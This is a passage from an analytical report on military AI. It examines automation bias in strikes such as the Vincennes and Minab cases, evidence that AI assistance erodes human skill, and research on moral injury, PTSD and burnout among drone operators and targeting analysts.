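After someone called out "F-14", the crew interpreted later information to fit that identification. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, while still fighting the gunboats. Someone suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers also knew that an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark the year before, so holding fire was dangerous too.

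Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, but the design made its correct data easy to misread. The large screens in front of Rogers showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. To learn whether it was climbing, someone had to compare altitude readings on a smaller display over several seconds. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma (2001) point to another likely source of confusion. During the encounter, Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a different aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked for the old number would have received correct data for that aircraft instead of the airliner.

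### Three kinds of misplaced trust

| | Patriot, 2003 | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system held | A wrong label: "missile" | Correct data: an aircraft climbing on a civilian route | A wrong classification: Revolutionary Guard facility |
| What people believed | The label | That a fighter was diving at them | The classification and, in some cases, that Maven would have flagged old data |
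| Time to decide | About a minute for the Tornado | Less than four minutes | Days, for a site that had changed years before |
| Deaths | 3 | 290 | At least 157 |

The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case of automation bias, since the Patriot crew acted on the system's wrong identification. A more sceptical crew might have waited and saved the aircraft. More scepticism would not have helped on the Vincennes, where closer attention to the Aegis data would have shown that the airliner was climbing. The Vincennes case isn't simply algorithm aversion either, because the crew never decided that Aegis was unreliable and thought they were acting on what it showed.

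At Minab, reviewers believed a wrong classification, as the Patriot crew had, but those who expected Maven to flag old data also made a second mistake by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound. Psychologists would call this an error of omission, although the usual examples involve an alarm that fails to sound. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven had no alarm for old data. Neither tests of its accuracy at recognising vehicles nor its record of past alerts would have revealed this problem. To find it, someone had to ask what the system didn't check and who was checking it instead.

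## Loss of skill and judgement

A reviewer with enough time and good reason to doubt the software still needs the skill to tell a sound target from a bad one. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how people can lose such skills once a machine does most of the work. The paper is about operators in industrial plants, but much of its reasoning also applies to an analyst who approves labels on drone video.

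An experienced operator could bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner kept overshooting. Skills fade without use, so an expert who had long watched a computer run the plant might perform like a beginner. The operator usually had to take over when something had gone wrong, which took more skill than normal operation.

Knowledge also fades without use. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a system works by acting on it and seeing what happens. An analyst who identifies vehicles from raw video makes many judgements a day, and colleagues correct some of them. Approving an AI system's label takes less thought, and if a strike follows and nobody investigates it, the analyst may never learn whether the label was right.

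Automation also tends to take over the easy cases. If software handles the 95 clear images in every 100, the analyst sees only the five ambiguous ones and gets little practice in recognising an ordinary lorry. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because operators rarely have to step in.

Cognitive offloading isn't always harmful. The risk depends partly on whether anyone will have to do the task without the tool, and whether checking the tool's answer takes the same skill as producing it. A clerk who adds up fuel loads with a calculator can spot an absurd total from a rough estimate, but an officer who asks a language model to compare two routes needs to know how to compare them to judge its answer.

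### Losing a skill and never gaining one

The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have. Augier and Porchia apply three terms from medicine to the same problem in the military: deskilling is losing an ability, never-skilling is failing to develop one, and mis-skilling is learning to do something wrongly because the AI did it wrongly.

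Never-skilling is probably the greater risk for junior officers and analysts. A major who has written dozens of plans and then spends a few years editing a chatbot's drafts can get back into practice, but a lieutenant who has only ever edited drafts has no skill to recover. The lieutenant's problem is also harder to notice because there is no better past work to compare it with.

Lack of training can be mistaken for loss of skill. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* cites the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as an example of skill degradation. The autopilot handed control to the crew after an airspeed sensor gave faulty readings, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. But the accident report listed the pilots' lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude among the causes, so they had never properly acquired at least part of the skill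 they needed.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done in the three months after, on days when it was switched off.

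*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from Norway. The doctors in the study worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
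| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| Rate without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |

The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth, even though each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The changes in Norway were not statistically significant, and the apparent improvement among inexperienced doctors almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

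The Polish study can't show that AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may simply have been busier. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the result as a "signal", its term for a finding that needs better evidence.

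The Norwegian trial is larger and followed each doctor through all three stages, but three of its seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. It also had no group of beginners who never used the software, so it can't show whether beginners would have improved more without it. Together, the two studies make a large, general loss of skill among experienced doctors look less likely than the Polish figures alone suggested.

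Endoscopists and analysts of drone video both search moving images for small things that are easily missed. However, a laboratory can confirm what an endoscopist removed, while an analyst may never learn what was in a lorry, and may be looking for something that has been deliberately hidden. Military analysts could therefore lose skill faster than endoscopists, but neither study measured that.

### Airline pilots

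Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots still controlled the aircraft and scanned the instruments well, even when they said they rarely practised. According to Werfelman (2015), they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

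The evidence on whether automation erodes manual flying skill is mixed. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots who flew an approach by hand, concluded that it erodes fine-motor flying skills. The loss of mental skills matters more for a headquarters, because when a shared digital map fails, the staff's task is much like that of a pilot keeping track of position without a map display.

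Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots' mental skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. "The more capable the automation gets, the worse the problem gets," Casner told Inside Science. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* explains that American regulators expect airlines to keep crews practising manual flight. Officers who get no practice doing their own tasks without automation may do worse than the pilots did.

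### Language models and independent work

Experiments with language models usually last minutes or weeks, so they are better evidence of missed learning than of the decline of an old skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with a chatbot that already had the answers, while the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these problems and skipped nearly twice as many as the other group, which solved 74 per cent.

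That gap was probably an overestimate, because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the chatbot could have helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment tested everyone before the chatbot appeared. The difference shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65 per cent, while those who asked for hints scored 76. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways.

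Much of the gap probably arose because the other participants had just practised on a series of problems by themselves, while the AI group had not. The result is therefore more relevant to a lieutenant learning to plan than to a colonel who already knows how. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had less reason to keep trying than a staff officer under attack would.

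Other studies have found mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school pupils did better at mathematics practice with a chatbot, but then did worse without it than pupils who had never had one. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library. Karny and colleagues, however, found no later loss after AI help. *Epistemic Transfer* also cautions that the harmful results don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

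In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The help may not have caused this gap, since weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. People's scores while using AI also overstated how well they later did alone. This result is more useful to commanders, because a staff that produces excellent plans with a chatbot may plan much less well without it.

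The evidence on writing and critical thinking is weaker. Augier and Porchia cite a study warning that people who write with language models risk "cognitive laziness" because they engage less with the task. Liu and colleagues note that earlier research on AI and loss of ability relied largely on correlations or small samples. Heavy AI use could correlate with poor critical thinking because poor critical thinkers use AI more.

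### Warnings from inside the military

The military sources mostly offer warnings based on civilian research. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports "scant evidence" that the Pentagon is maintaining users' skills or even monitoring how AI affects them. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat suggested that the rush to deploy AI models might explain this. French Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, said that people who use AI more will use their brains "in a different way" and must remain able to criticise its output.

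The article also describes how language models may make people's thinking more alike, a problem that tests of individual skill would miss. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on this effect, said the models may discourage experienced analysts from following a hunch, which can be how they spot a rare exception. Michael Hay, the Army psychologist who wrote for the Modern War Institute, adds that an enemy can more easily predict units whose plans are alike.

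The Cove, an Australian Army website, warns of "intellectual dependency", in which officers who let AI frame problems and generate options shift from thinking to supervising outputs. Ringquist and Thompson (2026) express a similar concern in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. Both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, so they see how mid-career officers work, but they report no test results from their students.

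Neither they nor Defense One nor Hay cites a study that tested how well officers work without AI after months of using it. A training school could run a simple study without the large field exercises Hay has in mind. It could teach one group of new analysts with software labels and another without, then give both groups unlabelled video after six months. Testing them again a year later would show whether any difference lasted.

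### When the tool fails in combat

An enemy can jam a network, destroy a server or feed the software false data. Hay compares this with the loss of GPS, which units already prepare for by practising with maps and compasses. Staff who lose an AI planning tool need to remember how to plan and know what is happening. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An officer who loses the tool in the middle of an attack has to work out the situation without that preparation, from radio calls and whatever notes the staff has kept.

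A smaller staff may be unable to keep up without AI even if nobody has lost any skill. If about 20 people with Maven can match a targeting cell of more than 2,000, as the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises suggested, a staff cut to 20 could do only about a hundredth of the work by hand. The force would have to accept far fewer strikes when working without Maven, or keep more people than it normally needs.

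Partial failure may be more dangerous than a blank screen, which staff would notice at once. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can bring the process back under control. In a headquarters, a digital map might keep showing an enemy unit where a sensor last detected it, and staff would need some independent sense of the battle to suspect that the map is wrong.

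### Moral judgement and practical wisdom

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) extends the argument about deskilling to moral judgement. She starts from Aristotle's view that people become honest or brave by repeatedly acting that way. Soldiers likewise develop restraint in using force by making decisions about it and learning from the results, and they lose this practice if machines make the decisions.

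Vallor doesn't think keeping a human on the loop solves this problem. A supervisor may have a fraction of a second to veto an attack, or dozens of drones to watch at once. To overrule a machine's judgement wisely, the supervisor needs experience of making similar judgements, and Vallor asks where anyone would get it once machines routinely make those judgements. The argument also applies to software that only makes recommendations. If an algorithm ranks the people in a terrorist network and advises whether to kill or capture them, the officers involved might need little more than technical skill.

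Vallor thinks the loss would matter even if machines made better decisions and killed fewer civilians. Professional soldiers differ from mercenaries partly because they accept moral limits on what they do, and a society can welcome them home on that basis. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will find this unconvincing.

Ringquist and Thompson make a related argument about practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to see what matters in a situation and decide what to do. Rules can't fully replace it, because no rule covers every case. For example, doctrine can require a commander to weigh civilian harm, but the commander still has to recognise that a crowd outside a warehouse has probably come for food. Ringquist and Thompson argue that officers who repeatedly defer to software form a habit of deferring, even if the software is right each time. They add that an officer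 who routinely ignores a useful tool also lacks practical wisdom.

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) objects that soldiers don't learn morality only in war. Hovd's example is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing civilians and advancing US troops to stop the My Lai massacre in 1968. Thompson came from a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been active in his church and the Boy Scouts. Most modern soldiers also see too little combat to build their whole moral character through it.

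Hovd is persuasive about basic moral character, because a decent person doesn't need practice to know that massacring villagers is wrong. Vallor's argument about practice is stronger for more specialised judgements, such as whether a particular military gain justifies a risk to ten civilians. These arguments are philosophical and don't include measurements of any decline, and Vallor accepts that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question.

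Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause moral deskilling by changing what military institutions can do than by changing soldiers' characters. The Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm teams show how an institution can lose moral expertise, although software didn't cause those cuts. The remaining officers may care as much as before, but far fewer people now have the job of looking for civilians.

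### The case for letting old skills go

Armed forces have often benefited from handing skills over to machines. Kahn describes how the Norden bombsight of the Second World War helped bombardiers calculate when to release their bombs. By the Vietnam War, operators could guide a bomb by pointing a laser at the target, and by the late 1990s they could enter its coordinates. A force that insisted on the older methods would have hit fewer targets. By the same reasoning, an officer who no longer plots positions by hand can spend that time working out what the enemy intends.

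Kahn says AI could, "in a perfect world", free people for higher-level decisions, such as those about complying with the law of war. Even Vallor accepts that computers have moved many workers from filing and copying to more demanding jobs. Vallor also suggests that AI could improve soldiers' moral skills by giving them more information about nearby civilians or feedback on their past decisions.

Whether this happens depends on how commanders use the time saved. The hours Maven saved before the Minab strike don't seem to have gone into closer checks. Time for harder questions also helps only people who know enough to answer them, and they gain some of that knowledge from the routine work the software now does.

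A tool can raise average performance even if people lose skill. In a hypothetical example, a staff gets 80 per cent of its decisions right without software and 95 per cent with it, but after years of relying on the software, it gets only 60 per cent right without it. If the software works nine days in ten, the staff averages 91.5 per cent, well above the original 80. But that average is misleading if the software fails on the day the enemy attacks and jams the network.

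A headquarters with a reliable backup can reasonably let hand plotting lapse, because staff can check a plotted position without being quick at plotting. But analysts still need to be able to identify targets from raw images, both to work when the software fails and to notice wrong labels on ordinary days.

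## Moral injury and strain among operators and analysts

An analyst can be troubled for years by a strike they approved. Braun (2026), in *Moral injury in modern warfare*, describes two main accounts of how moral injury arises. The psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues focused on acts that violate a person's own moral beliefs. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, emphasised a betrayal of "what's right" by a legitimate authority when the stakes are high. For example, an analyst who approves a strike on a house and then learns that a family was inside may feel guilty. If commanders had assured the analyst that the software checked for civilians, and it didn't, the analyst may also feel betrayed.

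Braun, a psychiatrist in Jerusalem who works with soldiers, argues that ordinary treatment can miss moral injury. A therapist may help a patient with PTSD correct a distorted thought, such as the belief that they should have foreseen an ambush, but an analyst who approved the wrong house as a target may be right to think they did harm. *Chaplaincy, Spiritual Care and Moral Injury* lists guilt, shame, loss of trust and spiritual or existential conflict as core symptoms, and depression, anger and self-harm can follow. According to *Moral Injury and Post‐Traumatic Stress Disorder in War*, the American psychiatric manual has only a code for a "moral, religious or spiritual problem". Medical records are therefore a poor guide to how common moral injury is.

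### How AI could add to the harm

Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, thinks faster AI-assisted decisions could leave people responsible for acts they felt they barely controlled. He calls this "nominal responsibility without genuine control" (quoted in Campbell, 2026, *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*). An officer who approves a target package without access to the original video is in roughly this position.

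AI and Faith's *The Chaplain's Paradox*, by the Navy chaplain Cynthia Kane, gives one of the few first-hand accounts of this strain. A Marine told Kane that a semi-autonomous weapon had identified a target and calculated the threat before the Marine decided to fire. "The system moved on and I was left remembering faces," the Marine said. Another Navy chaplain, Jonathan Alexander, uses the term "moral enmeshment" for feeling deeply responsible for an outcome one couldn't directly control. The Marine's account fits this idea, but it can't show that the software made things worse, because soldiers with ordinary rifles also remember faces.

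Lack of time may postpone moral reflection until it is too late to change anything. The US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour implied 72 seconds per target for each member of a team of 20. In that time, a person can check a location but probably can't think through whether the strike is worth the risk to the people next door. Kane argues that they will think about it eventually, perhaps after the war.

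Drone crews, by contrast, may watch one person for weeks or even years before a strike. Kirkpatrick calls this a "paradox of distance". His hypothetical operator sees a man plant a bomb in the morning, buy milk in the afternoon and teach his children football in the evening, and later takes part in killing him. This intimacy comes from cameras and long flights. AI could reduce it, because a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a name does not see the person's daily life.

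That reviewer approves many more names, though, which makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. If 2 per cent of approved targets are mistakes, someone who approves ten has about an 18 per cent chance of having approved at least one wrong target. After 100 approvals the chance is about 87 per cent, even if the person is just as careful.

Some operators and analysts will later learn that the machine was wrong. Staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence, and then learned about the school in Minab, could feel guilt and betrayal. Others will never find out, because the military investigates few strikes. Not knowing may protect them, or leave them with a doubt that nobody can settle.

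### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water to the cooling system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they concluded there was too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps, and more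 than a third of the core's uranium melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but they made it with wrong information from a badly designed control room. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Elish claims only that the blame concentrated on the operators and largely missed the people who had set up the conditions for their mistake, not that the operators did nothing wrong.

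Elish worries that the wrong person will be held responsible for a death, whereas philosophers who write about a responsibility gap fear that nobody will be. The wrong person can be blamed because military rules place responsibility for a strike on the operator and the chain of command, and may give the software company no formal share. But an inquiry can look beyond the operator. The British board found several causes for the loss of the Tornado in 2003 besides the crew's decision to fire. The unpublished investigation into Minab could also identify several causes, or it could blame only the last analyst who handled the record.

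Blame from others and moral injury don't always go together. Soldiers can feel guilty or innocent whatever an inquiry decides. Unfair blame could plausibly cause the sense of betrayal that Shay described, but Elish studied accidents and press coverage and didn't measure anyone's mental health.

### How AI could spare people

It is equally reasonable to argue that AI will protect the people who use it. Guilt depends partly on how strongly someone feels that they caused a death. Firing squads have sometimes loaded one rifle with a blank so that each member could believe they hadn't fired a fatal shot. An analyst who provides one of several checks on a software recommendation may feel similar relief. Distance could also help. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) describes a theory that people who experience combat through a screen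 react less strongly and so have a lower risk of PTSD.

Automation could also make the work less tiring. In *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, from the Special Operations Association of America, a former crew member on the Reaper, a large armed drone, describes watching eight screens at once while handling radio calls and more than 60 menus. Software could monitor an empty road overnight and alert the crew when something moves. It could also sort footage after a strike, so that fewer analysts have to look closely at bodies.

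These benefits depend on what commanders do with the time saved. Suppose an analyst has to watch ten minutes of disturbing footage for each strike, and the force carries out ten strikes a week. If software halves the footage per strike but the force then carries out 30 strikes a week, the analyst watches 150 minutes a week instead of 100.

### When relief is a bad sign

Feeling less guilt isn't always healthy. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people stop their moral standards from restraining them. They may blame an authority, spread responsibility across a group, use bland words for violent acts or stop thinking of the victims as people. Targeting software could make each of these easier. A reviewer can tell themselves that the system chose the man, that three other people also approved him as a target, and that he was only an entry on a list.

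This could turn the main advantage of shared agency into a danger to civilians. A reviewer who expects to feel responsible has more reason to open the original images than one who feels that the machine decided. *Crimes of dispassion* similarly argues that routine killing weakens moral restraint. Vallor's worry about moral deskilling is also similar, although a disengaged person may still be able to judge well and simply not try.

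Relief can also be justified. Someone who checked a target carefully and acted on the best information available shouldn't have to suffer for an error they couldn't have found. Both this person and someone who has stopped caring could score low on a guilt questionnaire, so researchers would also have to look at how carefully each reviews targets.

### Surveys and medical records of drone crews

The best available evidence comes from drone crews, who have been killing at a distance for more than twenty years. The psychologist Wayne Chappelle has led several surveys of US Air Force crews. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) repeated a 2010 survey of Predator and Reaper drone operators. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covered Air Force personnel who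 had seen at least one traumatic event in real time through their equipment. Nelson and colleagues used Army medical and personnel records from 2012 to 2014. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) surveyed Israeli drone operators by questionnaire.

| Study | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues | US Air Force Predator and Reaper crews | 10.7% reported high distress |
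| *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* | 715 US Air Force drone personnel | 6.15% had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD |
| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 US Army drone operators and about 676,000 other enlisted soldiers | 3.26% of the operators had a PTSD diagnosis, against 6.87% of the others |
| Gal and colleagues | 41 Israeli drone operators | No sign of clinical PTSD |

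None of these studies compares people who used AI with people who didn't, or gives a rate of moral injury. They are useful mainly for testing the assumptions behind arguments about AI.

Distance doesn't seem to produce unusually high rates of PTSD. Another Air Force survey, of 1,084 drone operators, put the rate at 4.3 per cent, below the 10 to 18 per cent often reported for troops returning from deployment. In the Army records, drone operators still had a 34 per cent lower risk of a diagnosis after Nelson and colleagues adjusted for factors such as age, aptitude and time since combat.

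The Army result is reassuring but doesn't prove that drone work is protective. Clinicians were also 35 per cent less likely to screen operators for PTSD. Among soldiers who took the screening questionnaire, operators' scores did not differ significantly from other soldiers' after adjustment. Operators may have needed less screening because they were healthier, or they may have been less willing to seek help. Nelson and colleagues observed each soldier for an average of about two and a half years, so they would have missed many problems that appeared later. The Army also uses drones a lot for reconnaissance, and the study treated all operators as one group whether or not they had taken part in a strike.

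In *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest that the low rates of PTSD may partly reflect how it is defined, because remote operators often haven't faced a threat to their own lives. The current American criteria weaken this explanation, because they also count repeated exposure to gruesome details, including exposure through a screen if it is part of someone's job.

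Feeling responsible does seem to matter. Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019) notes that, in the survey of 715 people, those who had witnessed more events in which bystanders died were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD. So were those who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. This is some evidence against the idea that sharing a decision removes the guilt. But only about 44 people met the criteria, and distress may have made some of them feel more responsible in hindsight. The link with bystander deaths also suggests that software that prevented such deaths would help crews as well as civilians.

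### Burnout and the strain on analysts

Burnout is much more common than PTSD in these groups. Gal and colleagues cite a survey of 296 American Predator and Reaper operators in which 14 to 26 per cent had high levels of exhaustion and burnout, and another of 900 operators in which 29 per cent reported mental exhaustion and burnout. A British review of 14 studies from five countries found severe emotional exhaustion in 25 to 37 per cent of drone personnel, according to a Vietnamese report, Báo Mới's *Vết thương vô hình sau những trận chiến UAV*. In the two studies that measured suicidal thoughts, between 4.4 and 8 per cent of personnel had had them.

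Much of this strain may come from working conditions. The review identified long hours, disrupted sleep and a shortage of experienced staff as important causes. In the survey of 715 people, those who worked more than 50 hours a week were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD. Gal and colleagues describe a study by Wood and colleagues, who interviewed drone crews and found no current cases of PTSD from remote warfare. Some crew members were distressed, but they didn't regard remote warfare as a major reason. If that is typical, an AI tool that shortened shifts could help crews more than one that changed who feels responsible for a strike.

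Surveys tend to find more mental health problems than medical records do. Kieffer and Stahlman examined US Air Force records from 2003 to 2019 and found that drone pilots had a lower risk of mental health disorders than people in the service's other occupations. But according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026), a 2023 review led by the psychiatry researcher Seth Norrholm concluded that drone crews generally have more psychiatric symptoms than crews of conventional aircraft. The two results involve different comparison groups, and pilots go through strict medical selection. Records also miss people who hide their symptoms, and pilots have good reason to hide theirs because they could lose flying duties.

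Intelligence analysts do work more like that of the people who review targets in Maven than drone crews do, but researchers know less about them. Tennies (2019) writes that almost a quarter of the analysts who supported remote US operations suffered mental health injuries. Some had insomnia, depression or nightmares up to three years after leaving the service. Georgia Butcher, an anthropologist who has studied drone personnel, says analysts are "long overdue" for inclusion in this research because they work with the same information as the crews and help make the decisions (DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025)).

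### Ukraine and Israel

The American studies may be a poor guide to Ukraine, where many pilots fly small drones from positions near the front. They can be close enough to their targets to be attacked themselves, so they may have both the fear that leads to PTSD and the close view of a death that can lead to moral injury. Xue and colleagues cite a rate of 21.5 per cent among combat-exposed Ukrainian troops in general for complex PTSD, which adds problems with emotions, self-image and relationships to the usual symptoms. There appears to be no published study that measures moral injury among Ukrainian drone pilots, with or without AI guidance.

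Xue and colleagues also write that operators who carry out strikes feel more guilt and moral distress than those who only watch. This is plausible, but they rely partly on the study by Nelson and colleagues, which didn't separate the two groups or measure guilt. They also give that study's PTSD rate as 8.2 per cent, but Nelson and colleagues reported 3.26 per cent.

The Israeli survey found that operators with more than three years in the job had a mean depression score of 5.69, compared with 2.58 for newer ones. Both were below the study's threshold of 8 for depressive symptoms. The senior group may have seen more violence or been tired after years of growing pressure. The participants were volunteers from a small community, and some may have doubted that their answers would stay anonymous. Gal and colleagues collected the data in 2014, before the war in which officers approved names from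 Lavender, and no published study appears to have followed those officers. Braun's more recent account is based on clinical experience with soldiers and has no figures.

### Chaplains and moral-injury training

Armed forces have begun to prepare for these problems without waiting for better data. In early September 2026, chaplains in US Army Europe and Africa held what Campbell describes as a small conference on the moral and spiritual effects of AI. They discussed the dissociation that can come from flying first-person-view drones in combat, and the risk that automated systems leave troops too little time to consider what they are doing.

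Other training deals with moral injury in general. Chaplains attended a seminar at Dover Air Force Base in December 2025, and the U.S. Air Force's *Moral injury symposium educates Air Force religious affairs teams* (2026) describes another at Travis Air Force Base the following month. In EIN Presswire's *Preparing for the Aftermath*, the Navy chaplain Jeltma recommends talking through likely ethical problems before a deployment, just as units train on their equipment. A targeting team could discuss what its members would want to know, and whom they would talk to, if they learned that they had approved a school as a target.

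Some chaplains want to be involved before anyone is hurt. Benjamin Reed, an Army chaplain who teaches ethics at Fort Leonard Wood, proposes training chaplains as AI ethicists to advise teams that develop military software. Kane wants designers to build "ethical pauses" into automated operations. A pause is practical for a planned strike on a building but not for a crew with ten seconds to stop a missile. It would also do little for an officer who gets no new information during it.

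Garlock, in *Renewed Moral Ownership*, recommends ethics education, cohesive units and good leadership, and argues that soldiers should begin by trusting those who order them into action. Such trust could prevent distress caused by false rumours. But Shay's form of moral injury occurs when an authority breaks that trust, so encouraging more of it could make a real failure more painful. Garlock's advice would work best in a force that openly admits its mistakes.

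There is little evidence yet on whether any of this works for people who use AI. Kane writes that units with embedded chaplains have much lower rates of moral injury, but cites a 2013 article, which can't show how well chaplains help people who use newer tools.

### Care for people who never left base

A drone operator may take part in a strike and be home for dinner. Norrholm and others call this change "psychological whiplash", and Norrholm says the services have tried to separate combat shifts more clearly from home life. A former British operator told The Telegraph that the most dangerous part of the day was the drive to work, according to Báo Mới. Someone in that position may feel they have no right to complain, and other soldiers may agree. When the Pentagon announced a medal for drone operators in 2013, troops called it the "Nintendo Medal", and the Pentagon soon cancelled it.

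Secrecy makes it harder for operators to get help, because they may not be able to tell their families or an ordinary therapist what happened. They may also fear for their jobs if they report symptoms. Britain's Ministry of Defence says it provides its drone crews with specialist mental health staff, working patterns designed to protect their health, and stress management training. An analyst who approves targets in an ordinary headquarters could need the same support, but is easier to overlook because people don't usually think of the job as a combat mission.

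Braun recommends peer groups, discussions led by commanders, and places where soldiers can talk to a clinician without immediately receiving a diagnosis. He points out that many armed forces now treat PTSD as an honourable wound, while moral injury may seem to imply that the soldier or the institution did something wrong. Commanders who fear that implication have a reason not to ask soldiers about moral injury.

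### A study that could answer the question

Kirkpatrick says that it is still an open question whether AI increases moral injury, and that the military needs more research on how different systems affect their operators. The evidence supports this conclusion, since there are plausible reasons to expect either harm or relief, and the main surveys didn't measure either effect.

Congress has ordered a study that should fill part of the gap. The defence budget law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to measure PTSD, depression, burnout and moral injury among drone pilots and among people who analyse combat imagery or assess targets. It must compare them with conventional aircrews and others, and judge whether the available care is adequate. The report is due in December 2026. Molly Campbell, a drone researcher at the Center for a New American Security, expects it to look back mainly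 at the war on terror, when pilots often worked continents away from their targets. The published description doesn't require the Pentagon to separate people who used AI from those who didn't.

New software usually reaches units in stages, which could help researchers study the effects of AI. If the military chose the order at random, units still waiting for the software could serve as a comparison group. Researchers would survey everyone before the software arrives and every six months afterward, using a tool such as the Moral Injury and Distress Scale, which *The role of measurement in moral injury care* examines. They would also record hours worked, footage watched, targets reviewed, and whether each person could see the original evidence and reject a recommendation. Without these records, they might attribute a rise in distress to the software when the units using it had carried out more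 strikes.

The study would have to be fairly large. If 10 per cent of people without the software developed serious moral distress and 15 per cent of those with it did, researchers would need almost 700 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because some people drop out and members of the same unit share a commander and go through the same stressful events.

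To distinguish healthy relief from moral disengagement, the researchers could give both groups practice targets that include known mistakes. If the people with AI felt less guilt and caught just as many mistakes, the software would probably be sparing them needless distress. If they felt less guilt but caught fewer mistakes, commanders should worry that they had disengaged morally. The researchers would need to hide participants' answers from their superiors and keep following participants after they left the service, since some of the analysts Tennies described still had nightmares years later.

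## Chatbots as emotional support for soldiers and veterans

Some soldiers and veterans now tell chatbots about feelings they might otherwise tell nobody, such as guilt over a strike. Almost all the research on whether this helps or harms people has been done on civilians. The few military studies concern older technology or ask veterans what they might do.

### Why a soldier might confide in a machine

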